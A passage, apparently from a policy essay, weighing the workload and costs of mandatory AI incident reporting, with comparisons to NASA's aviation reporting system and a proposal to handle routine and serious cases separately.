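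Broader reporting could also bring in a large number of reports, since tens of thousands of incidents were under investigation in September. If companies reported 20,000 a year and an official spent half an hour on each, the work would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time staff. NASA's aviation system handles five times as many reports. Recognising the few that matter would be harder, because an official who has read thousands of harmless reports may dismiss the next one, much as OpenAI's on-call staff dismissed the alert of 27 June. Companies could send routine cases as regular totals and report separately any case that affected an outsider or surprised their own experts. If the reports were confidential, the public would not see most of them and so would not lose patience with false alarms.

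The direct costs are modest. Existing state laws require little more than a date and a short summary of each incident, and even METR's $71 million has to cover research as well as assessments. Delay could cost developers much more if an assessor's finding or a preset limit holds back a model they have already paid to train. Companies that accept such arrangements voluntarily bear that cost while their competitors may not, which is an argument for making the arrangements mandatory for all developers.
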